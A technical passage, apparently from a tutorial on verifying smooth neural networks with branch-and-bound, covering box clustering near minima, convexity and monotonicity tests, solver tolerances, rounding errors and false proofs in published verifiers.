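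The relevant dimension can also be lower than the number of inputs. The network's output depends on the input only through the weighted sums of the first layer. If an image has 784 pixels and the first layer has 100 neurons, the image can change in at least 684 independent directions without changing any pre-activation or the output. Along these directions λ is 0, which violates the assumptions of Wechsung and colleagues. Du and Kearfott also note that their analysis does not apply in that case.

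A search that cuts inputs may have to divide the domain along these flat directions, and if it does, the number of boxes for an interior minimum grows with 1/m even at order 2. A search that cuts pre-activations never divides these directions, so its n is at most 100 here.

The prefactor also depends on the pre-activations. Each neuron contributes to K in proportion to the curvature of its activation near the minimiser and to its weight in the output. A search that picks its cuts well therefore rarely needs to cut a neuron whose activation has little curvature there, but it may have to cut a strongly curved one at every level. If the pre-activations of all the strongly curved neurons depend on only a few independent combinations of the inputs, those combinations largely determine how fast the number of boxes grows.

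## Closing the boxes around a near-zero minimum

Du and Kearfott derived the cluster problem for a search without acceleration procedures, which are extra tests that discard or shrink boxes. Most of these tests use derivatives of h and take time on every box, so it's worth checking that the search is clustering before adding them.

### Reading a run log

The table shows the log of the four-neuron network at m = 0.000001 with interval arithmetic and repeated halving.

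| Halvings | Box width | Open boxes | Lowest bound | Share of the domain still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 | −0.772 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 3 | −0.414 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.188 | 4 | −0.220 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.094 | 5 | −0.114 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.047 | 8 | −0.058 | 13% |

The open boxes form a cluster around x = 0. They cover less and less of the domain, but their number rises. The lowest bound moves towards zero, roughly halving each round, but never reaches it on its own.

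Bounds that are merely loose at the root produce a different pattern. With m = 0.5 and the same bounds, the logged counts of open boxes are 1, 2, 2 and 0. The boxes stay open because they are too wide, regardless of where they lie, and they all close once their width falls below some threshold. Splitting alone fixes this, although it may take too long with many inputs. If the lowest bound instead levels off at a negative number, that suggests the bounds are inconsistent.

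With more than two or three inputs, the user can't see where the open boxes lie, but can run gradient descent on h from the centres of a few dozen of them, keeping each run inside the domain. If most runs end at the same input and h is close to 0 there, the search is clustering. If most runs end where h is well above 0, the bounds are loose.

A bound that drops after a split isn't a sign of either problem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that the bound should rise along a chain of splits, but occasionally doesn't in tools such as α,β-CROWN.

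### The monotonicity test

If interval arithmetic shows that the derivative of h with respect to one input is positive on a whole box, the minimum over the box lies at the lower end of that input's range. The search can fix the input there, which removes one dimension from the box. If the face at that end isn't on the boundary of the domain, the search can drop the box, because the minimum of h over the whole domain can't lie in it.

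On the running example, the derivative of g is at least 0.027 on [0.125, 0.5] and at most −0.48 on [−0.625, −0.25], so both boxes can be closed without further splitting. Interval arithmetic would have split them into five and three pieces, respectively.

One backward pass through the network in interval arithmetic bounds all the partial derivatives, so the test takes about as much computation as another interval bound on h. It is most useful in robustness queries. If every partial derivative has a fixed sign on the box, the minimum is at a known corner, and evaluating the network there determines whether the property holds on the box.

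The test can't remove a box around a minimum inside the domain, because the slope there is zero. Near x = 0 in the running example, it fails on at most two boxes at each level, those whose centres lie within about 0.83 widths of 0. The number of open boxes then stops growing, but the search must continue until the box width is about m/1.26.

### The convexity test

Closing the remaining boxes requires second derivatives, which can show that h is convex on a box. If it is, any local minimum in the box is also global, so one local minimisation finds the lowest point.

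The test bounds the second derivative with interval arithmetic. For the running example,

g''(x) = s(x + 1) − s(x − 1) − 4s(2x + 1) + 4s(2x − 1), with s(z) = −2·tanh(z)·(1 − tanh²(z)).

At x = 0, g'' is 3.84. The convexity test correctly fails on [−0.25, 0.5], because g'' is −0.51 at x = 0.5. Halving the box once more gives [−0.25, 0.125], where the interval bound is g'' ≥ 1.74, so g is convex on that box.

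A local minimisation on a computer stops near the minimum, not exactly at it, so its result needs a certified error. Suppose that it stops at c and that h'' ≥ μ > 0 on the box. Then h lies above the parabola h(c) + h'(c)(x − c) + ½μ(x − c)², whose lowest value gives

L(B) = h(c) − h'(c)²/(2μ).

If the search stops where the slope is 0.001, the error is at most 0.0000003. A few more steps of Newton's method make it negligible.

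With interval arithmetic everywhere else, the search now closes the whole domain [−1, 2] with 13 boxes for every m between 0.000001 and 0.018. Adding the monotonicity test reduces the count to 7. Interval arithmetic alone needed about 4,000 boxes at m = 0.000001.

With n inputs, the second derivatives form the n × n Hessian, and the test must show that all its eigenvalues are positive everywhere on the box. A simple sufficient check is to take the lower bound of each diagonal entry and subtract the largest absolute value that each other entry in its row can have on the box. If every result is positive, the smallest can serve as μ, and the squared length of the gradient replaces h'(c)².

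### The exact tie

When m = 0, the same box settles a question that splitting alone can never settle. The argument also needs the symmetry g(−x) = g(x), which a program can confirm from the weights and biases.

g is symmetric, so its slope is 0 at x = 0. Because g'' is at least 1.74 on [−0.25, 0.125], the minimum of g on that box is at 0. There its four terms cancel in pairs without rounding, so g(0) = 0. The lower bounds on the other boxes are positive, which proves that g(x) ≥ 0 on the domain, with equality only at x = 0.

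Without the symmetry, the convexity test would still have reduced the tie to a single input, but second derivatives do not help a program recognise an exact zero there.

### Placing a box around the minimiser

Repeated halving may cut through the minimiser, so up to 2ⁿ boxes share it. Wechsung and colleagues name back-boxing and ε-inflation as strategies that can avoid this.

Back-boxing first finds the minimiser with a local search, then puts a box around it, proves what it can about that box, and removes it. Branch-and-bound then splits only the rest of the domain. One way to size the box is to start with a tiny one around the minimiser and enlarge it until the proof fails. On the running example, doubling from [−0.1, 0.1] gives [−0.2, 0.2] and [−0.4, 0.4], which both pass the convexity test, the second narrowly, with g'' ≥ 0.029. [−0.8, 0.8] fails. After [−0.4, 0.4] is removed, interval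 arithmetic closes the rest with 7 boxes, for a total of 8 without any monotonicity test.

Convexity is more than the proof needs. It's enough that the removed region contains no second stationary point, since a global minimiser inside the domain must be one. Schichl and colleagues build such exclusion regions from an interval version of Newton's method. With one input, let z be the approximate minimiser, let α be the length of the Newton step there, and let γ satisfy

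|h'(x) − h'(z) − h''(z)(x − z)| ≤ γ·h''(z)·(x − z)²

on some interval around z. If 4αγ < 1, the interval contains no other stationary point within (1 + √(1 − 4αγ))/(2γ) of z. For the running example, z = 0, α = 0 and γ = 0.69 on [−0.5, 0.5], so the limit is 1.44 and the whole interval qualifies, including the ends, where g is no longer convex.

This method requires third-order information. With n inputs, computing it takes on the order of n² times as long as evaluating the function once. For 784 pixels, that is a factor of about 600,000. Removing a box from the middle of the domain also leaves a region that can take up to 2n boxes to cover.

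Schichl and colleagues argue that a method must use the Hessian in some way, because with second-order bounds alone the cluster still grows exponentially with n. This is consistent with the thresholds on K, which describe relaxations tight enough to avoid that growth. Schichl and colleagues also know of no technique that removes the cluster at a singular minimum, where h is flat to second order in some direction.

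### Derivative bounds in recent verifiers

Tighter bounds shrink a cluster without treating the minimiser specially, and two verifiers from 2026 compute such bounds from derivatives of the whole network.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, extend an existing bound that uses the value and gradient of h at the centre of a box, plus a constant that limits the network's curvature everywhere. Their tool, HiTAB, also evaluates the Hessian at the centre, so it needs a global constant only for how fast the Hessian changes. They tested it on a tanh network with six inputs and two layers of 32 neurons that steers a simulated quadrotor. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the time per box is the ratio of the other two columns.

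| Tolerance and bound | Boxes | Time | Time per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, gradient | 908,000 | 320 s | 0.35 ms |
| 0.01, HiTAB | 120,000 | 109 s | 0.91 ms |
| 0.001, gradient | 1,613,000 | 555 s | 0.34 ms |
| 0.001, HiTAB | 435,000 | 531 s | 1.22 ms |

At the tighter tolerance, HiTAB needs 3.7 times fewer boxes but saves almost no time. In the integral estimate, the number of boxes at order 2 is proportional to K^(n/2), so a bound that takes c times as long per box saves time only if it lowers K by a factor of more than c^(2/n). With six inputs and c = 3.6, that threshold is 1.5.

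HiTAB's bound is still second order in general, because its formula bounds the linear, quadratic and cubic terms separately. With one input, if the minimiser is at the end of a box, the linear term alone makes the bound too low by λw²/8, where λ is the curvature. If the minimiser is at the centre, the linear term vanishes, leaving only the cubic error, which is another reason to centre a box on the minimiser.

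Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, verify Lyapunov functions that are themselves tanh networks. For each box, they compute bounds from a Lipschitz constant, the gradient and the Hessian, and keep the best one. They compared this with using the Lipschitz constant alone, and reported times but not numbers of boxes. On a pendulum with two state variables, the Lipschitz constant alone took 0.17 seconds for the hardest condition, and the combined bounds took 0.71. On a cart with a pole, which has four state variables, the Lipschitz constant alone hadn't finished after four hours, while the combined bounds took 13 seconds. On a robot arm with eight, the combined bounds took nine and a half hours.

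A Lyapunov function must be 0 at the resting point, so there is always an exact tie there. Wei and colleagues leave out a small ball around that point to avoid numerical trouble, but their definition of V also causes a problem there. They set V(x) = F(x) − F(0) for a network F, which makes V(0) exactly 0 but doesn't guarantee a zero slope, and if the slope is nonzero, V is negative somewhere next to the resting point. Using F(x) + F(−x) − 2F(0) instead would make the slope exactly 0 by symmetry, and the convexity test could then close the ball, as it does for g. However, such a V takes the same value at x and −x, which doesn't suit every system.

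### Why these tests fail with many inputs

The convexity test needs a smooth h with a curved minimum inside the domain, and a box on which the Hessian barely changes. Small control networks can meet these conditions. Image classifiers usually don't, for several reasons:

- For 784 pixels the Hessian has 307,720 different entries, and the errors of 783 of them add up in every row, so the box has to be very small before the check succeeds.
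- If the first layer has fewer neurons than there are pixels, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and the test has to use that layer's pre-activations as its variables.
- Bounds on second derivatives can grow quickly with depth. Wei and colleagues restrict their networks to a fixed Lipschitz constant, which makes their Hessian bound grow only in proportion to the number of layers. For ordinary networks it grew much faster in their comparison.
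- A clipped output or a ReLU layer puts kinks in h. If h is the smallest of several smooth functions, the verifier can still test each one separately.

A successful convexity test eliminates only the cluster of boxes around the minimum. With five copies of the running example, each with its own input, the cube where every input lies in [−0.4, 0.4] passes the test, so the work no longer depends on how small m is. But the cube fills only 0.13% of the domain, and the search still has to split the rest in five dimensions.

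### Training for a larger margin

Whoever verifies a network can often retrain it too, and then the easiest remedy may be to move the minimum away from zero. Wei and colleagues do this with a training loss that penalises the network whenever a requirement holds at a sampled state by less than a chosen margin. They start with a large margin and lower it gradually. The margin has to cover the states between the samples.

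Shi, Li and Hsieh (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the verifier's own bounds and split the domain during training. On the largest quadrotor system they tried, verification was more than 11 times faster than with training on counterexamples, and the region of states for which they could prove stability was 164 times larger.

The number of boxes depends on the margin m relative to the prefactor K. Scaling up the last layer multiplies both by the same factor, so the search closes exactly the same boxes. With a first-order method, a fourfold increase in m/K halves the number of boxes for one input and divides it by about 32 for five inputs. The reduction is much smaller with second-order bounds.

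A smaller K may restrict what the network can represent. Wei and colleagues accept this for their Lipschitz networks, but warn against very small constants, because at a fixed tolerance the apparent speed-up comes only from a loss of relative precision. Training for increasing functions has a similar limit. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses functions split into a difference of two increasing ones, which can be bounded on a box from two corner values. The running example already has that form, but the resulting bound is the interval bound, so the cluster remains.

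Training cannot remove a tie that the requirement creates. A classifier that assigns two labels has inputs where their scores are equal, and any region that contains such an input has a minimum margin of zero or less.

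## Time limits, solver tolerances and rounding

Convexity tests rarely work on large networks, so the search has to rely on splitting, and it usually reaches its time limit long before its upper and lower bounds come within ε of each other. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, though it resolves more with a longer limit.

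### What a stopped search has established

Suppose the interval-arithmetic search on the four-neuron network with m = 0.000001 stops after six rounds of halving. The lowest bound among the open boxes is −0.058. Every closed box has a positive bound, so h is at least −0.058 on the whole domain. The lowest value of h at any tested point is 0.00012, so the margin lies between −0.058 and 0.00012. The property holds on the closed boxes, which cover 87.5% of the domain.

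The closed share is not the probability that the network is safe. If m were −0.000001, the network would be unsafe, with all violations within about 0.0007 of x = 0, but the log up to this round would look almost the same.

We can also estimate from the log how much more time the proof needs. The lowest bound roughly halves in each round, so it should become positive after 22 rounds, at a box width of about 0.0000007. This takes a moment with one input, but with five inputs and the same bounds, no practical time limit would be long enough.

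A search that splits pre-activation ranges doesn't produce a list of input regions, but the user can still estimate the closed share by running random inputs through the network and finding the fraction whose pre-activations fall in a closed box.

### GenBaB with 300 seconds per problem

Shi and colleagues' experiments show how often a time limit decides the outcome on smooth networks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. For each network, they removed the easy cases and those that an attack could refute, then kept the first 100 remaining images. GenBaB had 300 seconds per image on one graphics card.

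| Network (layers × neurons) | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 | 42 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 24 | 76 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 | 51 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 | 90 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 | 40 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 22 | 78 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 | 18 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 61 |

Over all twelve networks in this experiment, GenBaB proved 558 of the 1,200 cases. The other 642 are undecided, since the attack found no violation in any of them. Wider networks were harder to verify. Going from 100 to 500 neurons per layer cut the number of proofs by more than half for sigmoid, sine and GELU. Depth had no consistent effect. Going from four to six layers of 100 neurons reduced the number of proofs from 49 to 10 for tanh but raised it from 58 to 64 for sigmoid.

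The filter makes these numbers look worse than they would on a random sample of images, and makes comparisons between settings unreliable. For example, on the 4 × 100 sine network, GenBaB proved 60 cases at a perturbation of 1/255 and 65 at 2/255. For a given network and image, a larger perturbation can only make the property harder to prove, so the two experiments must have used different images or different networks.

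Shi and colleagues also tested networks from earlier papers without this filter, on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB proved 71 cases, and attacks showed that at most 93 could be true, which leaves 22 undecided. With nine layers, it proved 62 cases with or without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to help, possibly because these networks had not been trained for robustness.

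### Results from 2026

More recent tools do better on some problems with curved functions. Ladner and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 power-planning problems, whose constraints involve sigmoid, sine and squares. Six tools solved all 72 problems on a digit classifier that contains sigmoids. But both benchmarks combine curved functions with ReLU layers, so they are weak evidence about large networks in which every activation is curved.

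Timeouts remain common on image classifiers. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods that make certification easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, including 14.33% of those on one classifier.

A result like this is best reported as a range. That network classified 85.37% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% as robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the figure would be 74.61%, so the true share lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. Reporting only the lower number does not overstate robustness, but it makes a network whose cases time out look worse than one whose cases the verifier refutes.

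### The search tolerance

A search that finishes in time can still give a wrong answer because of a small numerical error. The running example with m = −0.000001 is a useful test because the network is unsafe, but an error of just over a millionth in the wrong direction can lead the search to "prove" it safe.

With activation envelopes and a search tolerance of ε = 0.00001, the search stops after nine rounds of halving, with L = −0.000006 and U = 0.0000008. Both bounds are correct, and the tool should report a near-violation. It reports a false proof only if it treats the property as proved because U is positive or because L is above −ε. Requiring L > 0 on every box, whatever the value of ε, prevents this error.

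### Solvers that stop slightly too early

Some verifiers pass their relaxations to an outside solver for linear programs (LPs) or mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver's solutions may violate each constraint by up to a feasibility tolerance, often a millionth.

Violating the original problem's constraints does not invalidate a lower bound, because it only lets the solver find values below the true minimum. A second tolerance, on the conditions that certify a solution as optimal, can invalidate the bound because it lets the solver stop slightly above the minimum and report that value.

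Suppose an LP has 400 pre-activations, each with a range of width 3, and the solver stops when moving any of them could still lower the objective by 0.000001 per unit. The true minimum could then be as much as 400 × 3 × 0.000001 = 0.0012 below the reported value, which is 1,200 times the margin of 0.000001 in the example.

A checked dual bound solves this. Write the LP as minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each xⱼ between lⱼ and uⱼ. The solver also returns multipliers y, one for each constraint. Replace any negative multiplier by 0 and compute r = c − Aᵀy. Then every permitted x satisfies

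c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + Σⱼ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

The right-hand side is a valid lower bound for any y ≥ 0, so inaccurate multipliers from the solver only make the bound looser. Linear bound propagation has the same advantage, since its bound is valid for any slopes and multipliers it uses.

An MILP solver runs its own branch-and-bound and stops when its gap is small, so the verifier must use the solver's lower bound, not the value of the best solution found. The verifier needs the same care when it uses a solver to compute pre-activation ranges or show that a box is empty, because a slightly too narrow range leaves out real inputs, and later layers can magnify the error.

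The convexity test can fail in the same way if a tool omits the correction for an inexact local minimisation. Suppose the minimisation on the box [−0.25, 0.125] stops at x = 0.001. There h = 0.0000009, and a tool that takes this value as the minimum reports a false proof. With the correction, the bound is −0.0000033, so the box stays open.

Many verifiers also use a small numerical search to find the tangent lines for smooth activations. The fourth neuron of the running example has the root range [−3, 3]. Its lower line passes through the right end of the tanh curve and touches the curve at about −0.970. GenBaB finds such points by bisection. A tangent point 0.001 too far to the right would put the line 0.0026 above the curve at the right end, making the lower bound false. A tangent point slightly too far to the left always gives a valid bound, so the verifier should use the left end of the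 final bisection interval.

### Rounding

Computers round the result of almost every operation, to about seven significant decimal digits in the 32-bit format and about sixteen in the 64-bit format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output of the four-neuron network near x = 0 can be wrong by about 0.0000004, if the tanh routine is accurate to the last digit. This error is less than half the margin in the example, but it could hide a violation of 0.0000001.

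Rounding errors grow with the size of the network. When a neuron adds up 100 terms whose absolute values sum to 10, the error in 32-bit arithmetic can reach 0.00006, and later layers can magnify it. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error from the same sum can reach about 10⁻¹³.

Outward rounding prevents false proofs caused by rounding error. Whenever the verifier computes an interval, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval contains the exact result. For tanh or sigmoid, it also has to widen the interval by the largest error the library routine can make. A simpler but cruder method is to bound the total rounding error in advance and close a box only when L exceeds that bound.

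Rounding may make a very small margin unprovable. It widens the bounds by an amount that doesn't shrink as the boxes do, so if that amount exceeds the margin, further splitting doesn't help and the search runs until its time limit. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic usually solves this, but the search then takes longer and needs more memory.

### When the deployed network computes something else

Outward rounding keeps bounds valid for the exact network, which computes with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, and its output depends on the precision and on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding can give bounds that exclude the deployed network's output if the bound computation and the network add terms in different orders.

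They also tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on a digit classifier that they had modified to behave differently in different computing environments. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier failed the test that depended on precision. The networks were modified deliberately, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. They matter most when the user doesn't trust the source of the network.

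Jia and Rinard (2020) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For a pretrained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They advise that a verifier must model both its own rounding and the network's, either accurately or conservatively. Szász and colleagues note that this attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions.

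Szász and colleagues say that in a deterministic environment, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network as long as it follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Many environments, such as graphics cards that add terms in parallel, don't have a fixed order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

A verifier may not need that order, however. The error estimate used above for the neuron with 100 terms holds for every order of addition, so a verifier could widen each neuron's interval by that estimate, computed for the lowest precision in use. The bounds would be looser but would also cover the deployed network. Szász and colleagues don't propose a verifier of this kind.

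### Wrong "verified" answers

Users rarely notice a false proof because they seldom look for a counterexample after a tool has ruled it out. In the clearest published example, Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the verifier Marabou had proved 96 of 100 cases for the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that an attack showed at most 92 could be true. If both counts refer to the same images, at least four of the proofs must be false.

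In VNN-COMP 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers that also contain curved operations. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the result later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver. No participant could refute any problem in the benchmark, so comparing the tools' answers couldn't expose the error.

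Solvers have also caused errors in other verifiers. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed a network that triggers numerical errors in the MILP solver inside a verifier. When Szász and colleagues tested their own selection of verifiers on this network, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation, gave wrong results. The tools that relied on bound propagation alone detected the problem.

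### Testing verifiers on known violations

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to catch false proofs. It contains 26 networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations and 206 known violations that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A tool that reports a property as "verified" despite one of these violations must have a bug. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems, so developers can't assume that every property fails. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which are among the strongest tools.

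VNN-COMP has since adopted a version of the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every problem in that year's version had a violation. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 edition, several tools proved 14 of the 60 problems without a penalty. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong answer. The 150-point penalty put it behind Vibecheck, which made no errors but solved six fewer problems. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

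Over the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones. The competition's error counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so they don't give the rate of false proofs. The networks in the 2026 version of the benchmark use only ReLU, so they don't test the tangent lines and other relaxations that smooth networks need. The sigmoid and tanh networks of Zhou and colleagues test those better.

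In 2026, the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the property only to within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, a counterexample had to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the network's output missed the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a tool that had answered "holds".

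In the running example at m = 0.000001, the input x = 0 would fall into this category, since h(0) is only a millionth above zero. A tool that returned it as a violation would score 10 points, and so would a tool that proved the network safe. The rule is reasonable for a competition, where a rounding difference can't be distinguished from a near-violation. A user who needs to know which answer is right has to evaluate h(0) with outward rounding.

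Checking a proof is harder than checking a counterexample, because the checker must confirm the bound on every closed box. Some verifiers produce proofs that an independent program can check, though Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is tied to a specific base verifier. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For a smooth network, the proof would have to include the boxes, the lines used for each activation and the multipliers, and the checker would recompute each bound with outward rounding.

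## What each verdict says about safety

Even without numerical errors, a verdict describes only the margin m, the smallest value of h on the domain. The table shows what each of the four possible search outcomes implies about m. L is the lowest lower bound over all boxes, and U is the lowest value of h at any tested input.

| Verdict | What follows for m | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved: L > 0 | m ≥ L > 0, so every input in the domain meets the requirement | Inputs outside the domain |
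| Violated: a checked input has h ≤ 0 | m ≤ 0 | How many other inputs fail, and by how much |
| Within tolerance: L ≤ 0 < U and U − L ≤ ε | −ε < m ≤ ε | Whether the network is safe |
| Stopped early: L ≤ 0 < U with a larger gap | L ≤ m ≤ U | Whether the network is safe |

Two "within tolerance" results can mean quite different things. After nine rounds of halving, the four-neuron network with m = 0 has bounds L = −0.0074 and U = 0.000002, so almost all the margins still possible are negative. With m = 0.005, the bounds are L = −0.0024 and U = 0.005, so most of the possible margins are positive. A report should therefore give L and U as well as ε.

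A solver's "δ-sat" verdict shows that m is at most δ. It gives no lower bound on m, so the network may be outside the tolerance and fail by a wide margin.

### Two meanings of "ε-verified"

Tools and papers use a tolerance ε in two ways that lead to very different claims.

With an alarm tolerance, the tool reports "verified" only after proving h > 0 exactly. The tolerance affects only alarms, which may identify an input where h is slightly positive. Charon works this way, and so does a δ-complete solver when given a description of the violation.

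With a proof tolerance ε, the tool reports "verified" once it has shown that h ≥ −ε, so the network may still violate the property by up to ε. A network with h = −0.005 at every input would pass at ε = 0.01, even though it violates the property everywhere.

One solver can produce both kinds of claim, depending on whether the formula describes the violation or the requirement. The definitions of Kong and colleagues let the user state the requirement directly, as "h(x) ≥ 0 for every x". The favorable answer is then "δ-sat", which means only that h ≥ −δ everywhere.

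Isac and colleagues build the tolerance ε into the question by asking whether a network's largest output reaches −ε rather than 0. If reaching 0 is a violation, "no" proves more than the requirement demands. If reaching 0 is the goal, "yes" proves less, because the largest output could still be below 0. Taken literally, the new question only moves the hard case from a largest output of exactly 0 to one of exactly −ε.

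The table applies both meanings to the running example with ε = 0.01.

| Margin m | The network | Answers with an alarm tolerance | Answers with a proof tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | safe | "verified", or an input with h ≤ 0.01 | "verified" |
| 0 | fails only at x = 0 | an input with h ≤ 0.01 | "verified", or the input 0 |
| −0.001 | fails within about 0.023 of 0 | an input with h ≤ 0.01 | "verified", or a real violation |

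If the interval-arithmetic search closes every box with L ≥ −0.01 and never tests an input, it ends after nine rounds with the same verdict for all three margins. Testing midpoints would find the violation at m = −0.001 after five rounds, because the failing interval is 0.046 wide.

Testing gets harder as the number of input variables grows. If ten copies of g, each with its own input, share one output with m = −0.001, the violations fill a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of the domain. Gradient descent would still find them in this simple bowl-shaped function, but might not in a network with many local minima.

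### Asking for slightly more than the requirement

A user who doesn't know which tolerance a tool applies can still get a safe answer by asking it to prove h(x) > ε and setting its tolerance δ to at most ε. This strengthened property is equivalent to k(x) > 0, where k(x) = h(x) − ε.

- With an alarm tolerance, "verified" means k > 0, so h > ε everywhere. An alarm comes with an input where k ≤ δ, so h ≤ ε + δ ≤ 2ε there.
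- With a proof tolerance, "verified" means k ≥ −δ, so h ≥ ε − δ ≥ 0 everywhere. A violation of the strengthened property has k ≤ 0, so h ≤ ε there.

Either way, the tool proves the original property or returns an input where h is at most 2ε. However, if δ equals ε and the tool has a proof tolerance, the proof gives only h ≥ 0, which allows an exact tie. Proving h > 0 requires δ < ε.

Kong and colleagues use the same idea when searching for counterexamples, strengthening the counterexample condition by more than the inner solver's tolerance. In their experiments they strengthen it by 0.99δ and set the inner tolerance to 0.98δ. For δ = 0.0001 this guarantees a violation of only 0.000001, about the size of a typical linear-programming tolerance. Setting δ to ε/2 leaves more room for numerical error. A proof then gives h ≥ ε/2, and an alarm gives h ≤ 1.5ε.

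At m = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, a tool with an alarm tolerance could have proved the original property, but after the repair it must raise an alarm. A smaller ε fixes this. With ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.00025, either kind of tool must prove the network safe at m = 0.001 and reject it at m = 0 and m = −0.001. In general, a tool is guaranteed to prove safety if ε + δ is below m and the search finishes.

The limit of 2ε also assumes that the tolerance applies to k as a whole. If the solver instead loosens a separate equation for each neuron, the returned input can have a much larger h, so the user should evaluate the network at that input. Strengthening is unnecessary if the tool prints valid values of L and U, since the sign of L shows whether the tool has a proof.

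### Can a system that is nearly unsafe count as safe?

Gao and colleagues defend the alarms that a tolerance produces. An answer of "δ-sat" means that the system is unsafe or that a perturbation of at most δ would make it unsafe. In the second case, they argue, the system "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". They suggest choosing δ according to the errors the system should tolerate.

This argument is strong when h measures a physical quantity with a known error. Suppose h is a drone's distance from a wall in metres, and its position estimate can be off by 0.05. A computed clearance of 0.01 doesn't show that the drone misses the wall, so an alarm at δ = 0.05 is right. But an exact proof of h > 0 isn't enough either, since the true clearance could still be negative. The requirement should be h > 0.05. The argument is therefore a better reason to prove a stronger property than to allow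 a tolerance in the solver.

For a class label, the argument is weaker. The network picks the same class whether the correct score leads by 0.001 or by 10, and picks a different one only when the lead turns negative. Nothing in ordinary use shifts the scores by δ = 0.01, because the weights are fixed and 32-bit rounding changes the running example's output by about 0.0000004, which is 25,000 times less. An alarm with h = 0.005 is therefore not a sign of a wrong label, and a proof that h ≥ −0.01 does not rule one out.

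The argument is also weak when δ relaxes the equations inside the network. Ivanov and colleagues describe δ-decidability as relaxing all constraints by δ, and in their setting those include the network's equations. Every neuron may then be off by its own amount, which is how the three-layer example produced an alarm at a margin of twenty times δ. Digital hardware doesn't make errors of that kind and size. Such errors could be realistic on analogue hardware, where every neuron has its own error, but δ would have to come from measurements of the device.

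### From output tolerance to input distance

A tolerance on a score is more meaningful if it corresponds to an input error. Let Λ be a Lipschitz constant of h. If h > ε on the whole domain, then an input error of up to ε/Λ can't make h negative. A user who knows the size d of the sensor error can therefore set ε = Λd and prove h > ε.

In the running example Λ = 6 is valid, so proving h > 0.01 covers input errors up to 0.0017. The steepest slope of g is about 1.26, which would allow errors up to 0.0079. In deep networks the gap between the computed constant and the true slope can be far larger. For ten layers with a constant of 10 each, ε = 0.01 would cover input errors up to only 10⁻¹².

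It's usually better to widen the input box by the sensor error on every side and prove h > 0 on the wider box. This covers the same errors without relying on a loose constant Λ.

If h(x) is small but positive, a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance from x to any violation, but it doesn't show that a violation exists. If a tool has proved only h ≥ −ε, the constant doesn't limit how much of the domain can violate the property.

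### Lyapunov functions and the hole around the resting point

Besides the tie in its own value at the resting point, a Lyapunov function V has one in the requirement that it fall along every motion of the system. In continuous time, this condition is

h(x) = −∇V(x)·f(x) > 0,

where ∇V is the gradient of V and f(x) is the velocity of the state x. At the resting point the velocity is 0, so h is 0 too. In discrete time, h is the fall in V from one step to the next, and it vanishes there for the same reason. The requirement exempts this single point, but every box around it still has a margin of 0.

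*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that verifiers can report points arbitrarily close to the resting point as potential counterexamples. Smoothness isn't the cause, because *Hyperlyve* (2026), which certifies ReLU networks, also leaves a small numerical "hole" around the origin.

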